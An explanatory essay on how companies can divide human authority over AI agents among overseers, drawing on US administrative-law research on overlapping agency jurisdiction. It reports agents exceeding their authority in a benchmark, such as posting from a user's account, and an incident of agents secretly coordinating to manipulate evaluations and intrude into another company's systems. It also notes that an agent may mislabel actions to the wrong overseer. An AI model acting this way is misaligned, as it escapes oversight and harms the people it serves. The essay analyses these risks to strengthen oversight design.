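# Dividing human authority over AI agents whose actions cross domains

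## Dividing authority over an AI agent among several people

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by acting in other systems, such as by sending messages, changing databases or paying invoices. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. A single request may lead a general-purpose agent to spend money, alter a computer system and handle personal data within a few minutes. Companies usually make different people responsible for these matters, so someone has to decide which of them can approve or refuse the agent's actions, and which of them must explain what happened if something goes wrong.

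An *overseer* is a person or office with the power to approve, refuse or stop an agent's actions. An overseer's *domain* is the set of actions that overseer is responsible for. Dividing authority over an agent means defining these domains and deciding how to handle actions at their boundaries.

### How an agent acts and where a person can intervene

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and starts again. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or a payment order, and passes the results back to the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

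What an agent can do depends on its tools and its permissions for each tool. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes this range of possible actions from the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it chooses its own steps. The range of actions can be very wide, since an agent that uses a computer with a browser can do whatever a person could do with the same machine.

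Tools usually rely on credentials, the keys or tokens that prove to another system that the holder may act. Whoever issues a credential decides part of the agent's authority before any particular action comes up. That decision is easy to get wrong. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents across an enterprise, gives the example of a policy that lets an agent "read project logs". Someone has to translate that phrase into file paths, credentials and system calls, and a loose translation gives the agent more access than the policy allowed.

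People can intervene before, during and after the agent's work, in phases that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls specification, runtime and inspection. In specification, a person sets the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. At runtime, a person can approve or refuse a pending action, or stop the agent. In inspection, a person reads the record and revises the limits for next time.

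Few organisations could approve every step, so most proposals sort actions by risk. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), low-risk data reads go ahead with a log entry, and medium-risk operations must pass an automatic check on the server. Payments, deletions, permission changes, external messages and software deployments need fresh approval from the owner. The scheme refers to "the owner" in the singular, but a payment that also changes a permission may have two owners.

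Waiting for approval delays an agent's work, and requiring approval from several people can lengthen the delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the result of the held action, while the agent continues with the rest. Otherwise each approval becomes a bottleneck, and organisations have a reason to reduce what they oversee. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person also has no meaningful control, whatever their formal authority, if they receive the wrong evidence or become involved only after the consequential change.

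### Deciding beforehand and answering afterwards

Authority is the power to decide before an action happens. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the power a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources. Accountability comes afterward, as the duty to explain and justify what happened.

Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable taken alone, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would not obviously have overruled any single refusal. On their account, she still owes the students an answer, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Whether she also deserves blame depends on the answer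 she can give.

An organisation can make someone accountable for an AI agent without giving them the authority to intervene, or the reverse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control. The opposite failure is to give someone a stop button but not require them to explain why they didn't use it. According to *AOS*, technical design cannot create accountability that the organisation never assigned.

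Accountability is also easier to share than authority. Baum and colleagues argue that holding one more party responsible for a harm doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility, so the person who deploys an agent and the company that supplies it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. But two people can't both have the final say on a payment if one approves it and the other refuses.

### Why organisations divide oversight

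The most obvious reason to divide authority is expertise. An overseer who cannot judge an action adds little by approving it. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but lack the engineering knowledge to review it. The problem is worse with a general-purpose agent, because hardly anyone is competent in everything it can do.

Workload is another reason to divide authority. *AOS* treats reviewers' availability, expertise and response time as limited resources that a system has to schedule, much as it would schedule computing power. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated approval requests burden people, and that escalating a decision achieves nothing if the person who receives it lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent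 and how quickly they respond, because rare refusals and very fast answers may each be signs of rubber-stamping. Spreading requests over several people reduces each person's load, but it also means deciding who gets which request.

Organisations also divide oversight to limit what any one person can do alone. Computer security has long had a rule for this, *separation of duty*, which requires several distinct participants for a sensitive task. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank where a case handler can request a compensation payment but a reviewer has to approve it. If the handler could pay the compensation directly, one participant would be enough.

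Chen and colleagues measured this by listing 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials, and working out the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one under 13 configurations of three coding agents. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask for approval, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those, nearly half, needed both the agent and the user. In its "Full Access" mode, the agent could bring about all 599 alone. The permissive mode therefore added only two possible outcomes, but it removed the need for the user in 279 others. Another agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that bars the main agent from ordinary file editing. This mode did not change which outcomes the agent could bring about alone, because the agent could still change files through the command line.

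These coding agents had one human user each, so the figures don't measure how a company's departments share control. But the lesson about side routes still applies, because a security officer's veto over database access offers little protection if the agent can get the same records through a tool that only the finance department monitors.

### A notation for who is responsible

Let *A* be the set of actions an agent can take. For each action *a* in *A*, write *J(a)* for the set of overseers responsible for *a*, and |*J(a)*| for the number of overseers in that set. There are three possibilities:

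- |*J(a)*| = 1. One overseer is responsible. This is the normal case.
- |*J(a)*| = 0. Nobody is responsible, and the action is a *gap*.
- |*J(a)*| ≥ 2. Several overseers are responsible, and the action is open to contest. They may all claim the decision, or give different answers.

A *partition* is a division of authority in which |*J(a)*| = 1 for every action *a* in *A*, so each action has exactly one overseer. In practice, widening the domains to cover actions with no overseer tends to leave other actions with more than one, and trimming these overlaps can open gaps again. Legal scholars have studied both gaps and overlaps in government agencies.

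When *J(a)* has two members, the notation does not show whether both must agree or either can approve alone. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction for participants in general. A new participant *separates* authority if their consent is necessary and *replicates* it if they can act independently. Adding a second overseer who can approve alone makes an action easier to get approved, which is probably the opposite of what the organisation intended.

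It can also be sensible to aim for more than one overseer per action. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) studies how to design decisions that several participants take in sequence so that at least *k* of them are responsible whenever harm occurs. Its main result is that if redistributing control over the steps can achieve this, *k* participants are enough. An efficient algorithm can determine whether such a redistribution exists. With *k* = 2, the aim conflicts with a partition. A company might reasonably want two responsible people for its most dangerous actions and one for everything else.

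*A* may be the hardest part of the definition to specify. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do, and a series of harmless steps can have an effect that none of them has alone. A division that partitions the company's list of actions may therefore not partition everything the agent can do.

### A company with three overseers

A company might divide oversight of its AI purchasing agent among three offices, with finance responsible for payments, security for access to computer systems, and privacy for personal data. This division works well for most of the agent's work. For example, finance oversees invoice payments and security oversees password resets.

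**Action 1.** The agent is negotiating with a supplier's agent, which offers a discount in return for standing access (access that lasts until someone withdraws it) to the company's customer records. The company's agent accepts. The discount changes what the company pays, the access lets an outsider into a company system, and the records contain personal data, so *J(a₁)* = {finance, security, privacy}. Even if all three understand their jobs correctly, finance might well approve because the price falls, security might approve on condition that the access expires after a month, and privacy might refuse outright.

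**Action 2.** The agent enrols the company in an online marketplace where other firms' agents can hire the company's agent for tasks. Enrolment is free, gives no one access to a company system and transfers no personal data. None of the three domains, read literally, covers this action, so *J(a₂)* = ∅, the empty set. But the company has entered a new line of business, with customers it doesn't know and work it may be held responsible for.

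There is a good argument for redrawing the domains so that security owns the second action, because strangers' agents will now be sending instructions to the company's agent. But as the domains stand, the security office receives no request for approval, because nothing in the action matches the description of its domain. Reid and colleagues observe that once organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, each loses the power to control the whole system alone. After enrolment, the company can still withdraw its own agent, but it cannot govern everyone else's. Its best chance to decide is therefore before enrolment, but under the current domains it has no one to ask for approval.

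### How many overseers research on oversight assumes

Definitions of human oversight generally allow for several people, but most detailed accounts assume exactly one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that oversight is commonly understood as supervision by "at least one natural person", typically with authority to influence the system. Baum and colleagues explicitly limit their theory to a single person supervising one or more agents, leaving aside deployments in which several people share oversight. They think the structure of supervision could accommodate more people, but that the analysis of responsibility is harder to extend. The main scenario in Mirsky and colleagues is a personal assistant with one user. *Harness-MU* (2026) presents a system for agents with many users, motivated by the observation that standard agent designs implicitly assume a single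 user.

Work on agents with several users tends to rank people instead of giving them domains. *Harness-MU* places users on an ordered scale of authority, and *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a rule that an agent may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a senior user's conflicting request. A ranking would settle Action 1 only if the company had decided that privacy outranks finance, or the reverse. Most companies treat the two as separate departments and rank neither above the other.

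Gaube and colleagues are the clearest exception to the habit of assuming a single overseer. They argue that oversight can be spread across individuals, levels of hierarchy and organisations, and that effective oversight may often require this. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance over time, and compliance oversight of legal duties. In their example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager checks individual scores, a technician watches the aggregate figures, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the system. In writing down the roles, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. The exercise was done only on paper, so it doesn't show how often this happens in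 practice.

Authority there is divided by the level at which people watch the system, and all of them watch the same narrow task. IMDA's example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore is similar. A business owner is accountable for whether an agent that drafts reports is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and subject specialists approve each draft. Those roles cover stages in the life of one application. They would not settle whether finance or privacy decides about the discount in the other example.

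The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It says that when agents work across organisational boundaries or delegate to other agents, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates them) should maintain coherent oversight of the whole chain. Under the report, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs must reverse the agent's effects. This may be the organisation using the agent, the platform provider, or both.

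This rule works best when one party coordinates all the agents. In Action 1, the company and the supplier each run their own agents, and there may be no common layer for anyone to operate. Even when the rule picks out a single organisation, its finance, security and privacy offices may each have a claim to the decision.

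## What research on government agencies says about divided authority

Governments have long divided authority over a single activity among several offices, and administrative law, the law governing public agencies, records the results. The United States is a good source of cases because Congress creates agencies by statute, often decades apart, and leaves agencies, courts and regulated firms to work out which statute covers what.

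### Gersen's four combinations

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen analyzed the choices a legislature has when it gives a field of policy to more than one agency in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). He restated them for two agencies in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2013). The legislature decides whether authority is *exclusive*, meaning no part of the field belongs to both agencies, or shared. It also decides whether authority is *complete*, meaning the two together cover the whole field, or leaves some of it to neither.

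In the notation for overseers, authority is exclusive if |*J(a)*| is never more than 1 and complete if it is never 0, and a partition must be both. Gersen describes the combinations of these properties in the abstract, but American agencies provide a near example of each. The tobacco case comes from Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, and the others from Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a study of agencies that have to work alongside one another.

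- Exclusive and complete. The Department of Agriculture sets standards for meat, poultry and processed egg products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets them for almost all other food.
- Exclusive and incomplete. The FDA regulates drugs, but for many years it insisted that its statute gave it no authority to regulate tobacco as a drug. On that reading, the task belonged to nobody.
- Shared and complete. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, the law against monopolies and price-fixing.
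- Shared and incomplete. Before the financial reforms of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) both claimed security futures, which have features of each agency's products. Meanwhile, some financial institutions that were not banks escaped regulation.

None of these cases is entirely free of overlap. Fifteen federal agencies have some part in food safety. The FDA sets general standards for food, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pesticide residues on the same food. Dividing food by product gives each product one agency that sets its standards, but pesticide residues occur on many products. A company that divides its AI agent's actions into money, systems and data should expect the same kind of overlap.

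Gersen also notes that doubt about whether two agencies both have authority is closely related to doubt about whether either does. A vague phrase can create an overlap if both agencies read it broadly, or a gap if both read it narrowly. In the purchasing agent's case, "access to company systems" may or may not include enrolment in the online marketplace, so a chart of domains could look complete and still leave unclear who has authority over the enrolment.

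### Who judges the medical use of a drug

The action at issue in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) could be described as either practicing medicine or supplying a controlled drug. Oregon allows doctors to prescribe lethal doses of drugs to terminally ill patients who ask for them. The drugs are controlled substances under a federal statute that the Attorney General enforces. In 2001 the Attorney General declared that assisting suicide was not a legitimate medical purpose, which put doctors who followed the Oregon law at risk of federal penalties. Oregon challenged the declaration, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

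At the time, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. When several agencies shared responsibility for a statute, a court first had to decide which agency's reading to defer to. According to Gersen, the majority in *Gonzales* refused to defer to the Attorney General partly because he lacked the relevant expertise. It concluded that the Secretary of Health and Human Services had exclusive authority to interpret the statute on matters of health and medical practice.

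The result of the expertise test depended mostly on how the action was described. A prescription for a lethal dose is both a use of a controlled drug and an act of medicine. The health secretary is the obvious expert if the question is what counts as proper medicine, but the Attorney General has a much better claim if it is what counts as misuse of a controlled drug. The ruling blocked the Attorney General but didn't require the health secretary to approve or forbid anything.

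*Gonzales* fits the courts' longer habit of finding a single agency in charge. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Secretary of Labor and a separate review commission interpreted workplace-safety rules differently, and the Supreme Court presumed that Congress had given interpretive power only to the Secretary. There are good arguments for this presumption, since citizens know whom to blame and interest groups have only one agency to watch. Gersen objects that it treats expertise as fixed. If agencies build expertise in the hope of gaining authority, a court that gives the whole field to whichever agency has more expertise today removes the other agency's reason to learn.

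Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that the Supreme Court turned against *Chevron* deference in 2024, reasoning that it left agencies too much autonomy. Courts may therefore spend less time choosing which agency to defer to, but they still have to decide which agency may act.

### Why authority stays shared

Legislatures often divide authority among agencies on purpose. Two agencies may each understand part of a problem, and one can catch what the other misses. Gersen draws on the economics of delegation to add another motive. A legislature that cannot easily see how hard an agency works can make two agencies compete by threatening to take jurisdiction from the less expert one. Congress might even leave a boundary vague so that agencies will develop the expertise to claim jurisdiction. Jacobs, in *The Statutory Separation of Powers*, argues that Congress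 builds checks and balances among agencies much as the Constitution does among branches of government, although the right balance is hard to set in advance and tends to shift.

Other motives for dividing authority are more self-interested. Members of congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to receive a share of any new programme, and Freeman and Rossi observe that shared responsibility makes it easier to claim credit and pass on blame. They also use a bargaining model to show how shared authority can result from compromise. Suppose the President, the House and the Senate are negotiating over vehicle emission standards, and each wants a different balance between protecting the environment and protecting established manufacturers. If either an environmental agency or a transport agency acted alone, it would choose a policy that at least one of the three likes less than the status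 quo. Giving both agencies authority may produce a policy in between that all three prefer to the status quo. This result isn't guaranteed, because the agencies might settle on a different policy.

Agencies' powers can also overlap by accident, because Congress adds new powers to old ones over decades and nobody can foresee every way they will interact. The Federalist Society's notice for a discussion titled *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* gives the example of the CFTC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which went to court against each other over which of them had jurisdiction. Courts can create overlaps too. When the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, it gave the EPA a potential role in vehicle emissions alongside the agency that already regulated fuel economy.

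Accident is probably the more important source of overlapping authority over an AI agent. A company can create an overlap by connecting the agent to a new tool, without revising anyone's job description. If the purchasing agent could previously only pay invoices, and someone lets it sign suppliers up for data access, finance's domain now extends into privacy's.

Sharing also takes several forms, which is why Freeman and Rossi dislike the usual word, "redundancy". The two antitrust agencies perform much the same function. The agencies that patrol the border have different missions, such as law enforcement and conservation, but must work on the same land. A company that wants to run a power line across federal land may need approval from several agencies, any of which can block it. The supplier's discount offer is like the power line if finance, security and privacy must all agree, and like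 the border if each only has to take the others into account. In either case, the main problem is getting offices with different purposes to produce a single workable answer, and duplicated work is a minor issue.

### Why merging agencies does not remove the problem

Freeman and Rossi accept that putting one agency in charge is sometimes the right remedy, and cite a government audit that found 34 areas where duplication deserved attention. But they give three reasons why it cannot be the general answer. Congressional committees, agencies and their clients defend existing arrangements, so mergers rarely pass. The President has a stronger motive to reorganise than Congress does, but cannot do it on a large scale alone. And a merger may just move the problem inside the new agency.

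Freeman and Rossi's main example of merging agencies is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By their count, it combined more than forty agencies. Disputes over jurisdiction persisted between drug-enforcement and immigration authorities, and government auditors found that the arrangements risked duplicating investigations and endangering officers. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging the financial regulators would likewise turn a problem between agencies into a problem within one. It could also sacrifice benefits of division such as competition and mutual scrutiny. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, highlights their view that government has an "irreducible minimum" of overlap and fragmentation.

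One example can't show that mergers usually fail, and the department had an unusually difficult start. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on that example. When two kinds of expertise bear on one decision, the experts still face that decision after they move into the same organization. If a single "head of AI agents" replaced finance, security and privacy, every action would have a named overseer, but that person would still need to ask someone about the customer records.

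*The More the Merrier*, a reply by the Berkeley law professor Eric Biber, extends this account more than it disputes it. Biber sees a permanent trade-off: combining decisions helps coordination but lets different goals interfere with each other, while splitting them allows specialisation but lets offices obstruct each other. Whether overlap is desirable depends on the subject, the political setting and above all the relationship between the agencies. Some agencies collaborate on a common goal. Others lobby, as when wildlife agencies press the federal energy regulator to consider the harm that dams do to fish. Others hold a veto, as the Fish and Wildlife Service effectively does over projects that threaten endangered species.

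These differences affect how easily an outsider can get its way. Biber points out that an interest group trying to stop an activity needs to win over only the agency with the veto, but must win over both agencies if each can act independently. The opposite holds for someone who wants the activity to go ahead, so a supplier trying to get the discount deal approved would much prefer a company in which finance can approve it alone.

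Biber also calls for research on what happens inside agencies. An agency's professional culture and sense of mission affect whether it welcomes or avoids a new task, but scholars had concentrated on outside forces such as Congress, budgets and judges. He wants to know when agencies will cooperate unprompted and when someone has to push them. A company would need to know the same about its own departments, which it can't learn from an organisation chart.

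### Proposals to apply institutional ideas to AI

Several recent papers bring legal or institutional ideas to AI, mostly for purposes other than dividing human authority. Caputo asks when people should let AI systems make decisions about how to govern AI. In this comparison the AI system takes the place of the expert agency, and the people overseeing it take the place of Congress and the courts, which must control a body that knows more than they do. Caputo draws five lessons:

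- It is possible to balance an agent's freedom to use its abilities against the risk that it pursues the wrong ends.
- Delegation should be for specific, limited purposes, and some decisions may need to stay with people.
- Required procedures, such as giving reasons, can partly make up for an overseer's lack of technical understanding.
- Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate.
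- Relying on someone else's greater competence is sometimes sensible.

In one application, an AI system would propose the thresholds at which a developer must run a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject them. Caputo cites Gersen only on the gap in knowledge between agencies and their supervisors. The paper doesn't consider what happens when two human overseers claim the same decision, or when neither does.

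Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey three ways of using law in the design of AI systems: legal rules as a standard for a system's behaviour, methods of legal interpretation as a guide to its decisions in new situations, and legal concepts as models for problems of trust and cooperation. They also discuss the difficulty of deciding which jurisdiction's law applies to an action. It might be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, user or an affected person is. They expect that AI systems will in practice have to determine this, and they call for tests of how accurately systems do so. Choosing between two countries' laws differs from deciding which of two offices in a company has authority over an action, but both require someone to classify the action before applying the rules.

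*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on political economy, organisation theory and the study of how groups produce reliable knowledge, and makes little use of administrative law. It proposes seven principles for institutions made up of many AI agents: reciprocal contributions, authority that others can challenge, separation of functions, independent perspectives, correction of errors, human direction, and adaptation. It applies them mainly to scientific research by AI agents, where, for example, reviewers could judge whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves. Humans keep authority over goals and acceptable risks, but Törnberg does not divide it among particular overseers.

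American law has an example of this separation of functions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets and enforces workplace standards, while a separate commission hears cases against employers. Freeman and Rossi treat this as a case where too much coordination would do harm, because the commission is supposed to be independent. A company could similarly have one office write an agent's limits and another judge alleged breaches. Those roles would be easier to keep separate than those of two offices that both approve payments.

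### Overseers who share a superior

American agencies have their own budgets, answer to the President and congressional committees, and sometimes oppose each other in court. A company's finance, security and privacy departments usually answer to the same chief executive, who can redraw their domains without passing a law. The two political obstacles to merging agencies therefore mostly don't apply inside a company. Much of the account of committees competing for influence doesn't apply either, although departments have their own rivalries and budgets.

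Gersen's competition argument is also weaker here, because it works best if agencies want more jurisdiction, and Gersen reports mixed evidence that they do. The EPA, for example, argued that it had no authority over greenhouse gases before the Supreme Court ruled that it did. An overseer in a company may have even less reason to compete for approval requests, which bring work and blame but not necessarily more pay or staff. Overseers could therefore refuse responsibility more often than they compete for it.

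The argument about merging still holds, because a common superior doesn't automatically produce coordination. Gersen points out that presidents have to rely on information from the offices below them, and that each office can shade that information towards the result it prefers. In a company, finance may stress the savings from the supplier's discount while privacy stresses the danger to customers. A chief executive can settle their disagreement faster than a court could, but only if someone reports it, and the answer won't necessarily be better.

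Companies can also borrow an approach from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. In some disputes between the SEC and the CFTC, the Act requires the court to defer to neither agency. For consumer financial law, it requires courts to treat the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as though it were the only agency with a say in interpreting that law. A company could write equally clear instructions for its own departments before their first dispute.

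Jacobs describes divided agencies as a check on domination by any one faction. A company loses the independence of separate agencies, because the person who wants a deal may also be able to overrule every overseer. Dividing authority within a company therefore protects better against a careless department than against the company's own leadership.

### Decisions in seconds

Agencies work slowly even when a statute sets deadlines. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an agency that objects to a new rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has ten days after publication to petition a council of financial regulators. The council's chair can suspend the rule for up to ninety days while the council considers the petition, and the council can set the rule aside only by a two-thirds vote. Disputes that end in court can take far longer. In 1988 the Supreme Court decided which department a 1944 flood-control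 law had put in charge of certain reservoir contracts.

An overseer may have only seconds before an agent's next step, which makes consultation, negotiation and appeal much less useful for individual actions. These processes remain useful for writing the limits under which the agent works, since a company can spend weeks on a policy that the agent then follows thousands of times. Most of the agency cases concern who may make or interpret a rule, so they are more relevant to writing those limits than to approving a single pending payment.

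The ninety-day suspension is more directly useful, though agents would need a shorter one. The Act lets one person suspend a rule to stop the harm while a larger group decides whether to strike it down. An agent's harness could hold a disputed action in the same way, but a supplier's offer may expire in an hour. When there is so little time to settle a dispute, it is more important to answer Gersen's question of who has authority over which part of the field before the agent starts.

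### An agent that describes its own actions

In *Gonzales*, everyone knew what the doctors were prescribing but disagreed about what to call it and who could forbid it. An AI agent, however, may be the only source for both the facts and the label. If the purchasing agent reports the supplier's offer as a "price reduction", the request goes to finance, and the privacy team may never learn that customer records were part of the deal. The agent could make this mistake without intending to deceive anyone, if it classified the deal by its most prominent feature.

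Regulated firms describe their own products, just as AI agents label their own actions, and they have an incentive to choose a description that suits them. But an agency can inspect the product, and a second agency can notice that the product falls within its own field. Freeman and Rossi compare the second agency's scrutiny to a fire alarm. This check works for an AI agent only if the second overseer can see the action without relying on the first overseer or on the agent's label. Assigning each action to the most expert office can also fail when the label is wrong, because the expert can't judge a request that went to another office.

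Caputo's lesson about procedure is more convincing. American courts often lack the knowledge to judge an agency's technical decision, but they can require the agency to give its actual reasons and reject justifications it invented later. Caputo suggests that examining an AI system's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning might provide even stronger assurance than people get from human agencies. This assurance depends on the written reasoning matching what drives the system's behaviour.

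Companies have some reason to be cautious about taking agents' accounts of themselves at face value. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised way to communicate. They organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good reason for a company to check an action against independent records, such as the payment order and the permissions it changes, before relying on the agent to say whose approval it needs. It doesn't show how often agents report the wrong human overseer, because nobody was testing that.

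## How domains are drawn and actions are sorted into them

The company in the example divided its purchasing agent's work into money, computer systems and personal data. If it had divided the work differently, a different office might have decided on the supplier's discount. With any division, someone also has to describe each action before it can be sorted, and if the description is wrong, the action goes to the wrong office.

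### Four ways to draw domains

*Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014) distinguishes two ways of assigning authority to government agencies. *Substantive* authority covers a subject, such as air pollution or immigration. *Functional* authority covers a kind of task, such as monitoring, research, planning, setting standards, issuing permits or enforcement. Most agencies combine the two. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has separate offices for air, water and waste, and an enforcement office that works across all of them.

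For an AI agent, a company could draw substantive domains by tool, by subject or by the people an action affects.

If domains are drawn by tool, whoever owns a tool or database oversees everything the agent does with it. The harness already has the name of each tool the agent calls, so software can do the sorting. Every tool call has exactly one overseer as long as every tool has exactly one owner. This holds even when the agent enrols in a marketplace, because it has to use its browser or some other tool to do so. But a tool's name reveals little about what an action achieves, so the browser's owner would have to judge purchases, job advertisements and legal notices.

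Drawing domains by subject gives decisions to people who understand them. It works best when the subjects are easy to tell apart, as when one American agency protects marine species and another protects those on land and in fresh water. An agent's actions are often harder to sort this way, because one deal can involve a price, a password and a customer's address.

A company could also make each overseer responsible for a particular group of people, such as customers, employees or suppliers. The Internal Revenue Service similarly has separate offices for small businesses and tax-exempt organisations. This arrangement gives people outside a negotiation someone to look after their interests. But an action's effect on outsiders is often the hardest part to see when the agent asks for approval.

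Under a functional division, one office writes the agent's limits, another collects its logs, a third approves pending actions and a fourth deals with breaches. Camacho and Glicksman point out that two agencies that cover the same subject don't overlap if their functions differ. But the approving office still needs to understand prices, access rights and privacy, so dividing authority by function doesn't solve the problem of expertise.

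The supplier's offer, Action 1, goes to a different overseer under each scheme.

| Domains drawn by | What decides the overseer | Overseer of Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or resource | The tool the agent uses to accept the offer | Finance, as owner of the purchasing system |
| Subject matter | What the deal concerns | Finance, security and privacy all have a claim |
| People affected | Whose interests the deal puts at risk | Privacy, on behalf of customers |
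| Function | The kind of decision needed | The approvals office |

In the first row, finance approves the acceptance, and the agent then has to open the customer records to the supplier through the access-management system, which security owns. By the time security sees a request, the company has already agreed to the deal.

A company can use more than one scheme. Camacho and Glicksman argue that the best arrangement probably depends on the function, so it may make sense to put information-gathering in one place while several agencies carry out a programme. For an AI agent, a single office could keep all the logs while approvals remain divided by subject.

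Camacho and Glicksman also separate three features that reformers tend to confuse: how centralised authority is, how much it overlaps, and how closely its holders coordinate. In 2012 President Obama proposed combining six business and trade agencies into one department to reduce duplication and improve coordination. They object that a merger mainly changes centralisation. The new department would have had four divisions whose responsibilities still seemed to overlap, while Congress could have given the existing agencies distinct jobs, or made them consult each other, without a merger. If two of a company's overseers keep receiving the same request, the company can likewise redraw the boundary between their domains. If they keep attaching incompatible conditions to their approvals, they need to consult each other before answering.

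### From a pending action to an overseer

Classifying an action means describing it and then looking up the description in a record of who is responsible. If *D(a)* is the description of action *a*, and *R(d)* is the set of overseers the record lists for description *d*, then the request for approval goes to *R(D(a))*. This set should equal *J(a)*, the set of overseers who are actually responsible. The two can differ because the description is wrong, the record is wrong, or both.

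A request can go to the wrong place even when its description is true. Calling the supplier's offer a price reduction is accurate, but the request would reach the privacy office only if the description mentioned the customer records.

The agent, a software gateway or a person could write the description. The agent has the most information about its plan, but it is also the one being supervised. A gateway that all the agent's tool calls pass through can record the tool, the data and the recipient without relying on the agent's account, but it will have difficulty interpreting a contract clause. A person can interpret the clause, but slowly, and only if someone shows it to them.

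*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents judge the limits of their own authority, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent posts a reply from the user's account. Across four models and 24 configurations, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference overall.

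Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is only a correlation, and agents that ask may be more cautious in other ways. The tasks also put agents under pressure and left the forbidden action technically possible, so the 19.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use. No task required the agent to choose between overseers. But even a perfect record of overseers doesn't help if an agent doesn't realise it needs approval, because it never sends a request.

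Once an action has been described, the next step is to look it up in a record of who oversees what. This might be a policy document, a table of tool owners or the permissions in a computer system, and these often conflict. A new kind of action, like a new financial product that fits no existing category, may not appear in any of them. The request then goes to one overseer, to several, or to nobody.

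### Two formal accounts of authority

Two proposals from 2026 try to make this record precise enough for software to use. One represents who has the right to decide, and the other works out who is able to make an action happen.

Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, represents each grant of authority as a record with six parts:

- the *actor*, a role or an AI agent
- the *action*, such as approving or vetoing
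- the *object* of the action, such as a particular discount request
- the *context* in which the authority holds, such as a country or business unit
- the *justification*, such as a policy document or an act of delegation
- a score for how far actual practice departs from the documented rule.

In Shariff's worked example, which is also about discounts, a country manager may approve up to 10%, the regional director must approve anything larger, and finance must also sign off on discounts above 25%. Shariff checks this rule against five ways a company represents itself: its roles and informal influence, its business vocabulary, its written processes, its software permissions, and the real-world situation. These can easily conflict. For example, the software may still list the previous regional director, and staff may still take questions to that person.

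How a term is defined can by itself change who decides. Sales may calculate a discount as a percentage of the list price, while finance uses the price after standard terms. Suppose the list price is €100 and standard terms bring it down to €80. Sales would count a further €9 off as a 9% discount, which the country manager can approve. Finance would count it as 11.25%, which makes it the regional director's decision.

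Before acting, an agent would look up the permission it was about to use and trace it back to the record. If the record showed a large gap between rule and practice, or lacked confirmation from business, technical and governance staff, the agent would have a reason to escalate to a person. Shariff has not yet tested the score in a real organisation. The framework ties each record to a single object, and Shariff acknowledges that it can't yet represent obligations that take several steps to fulfil.

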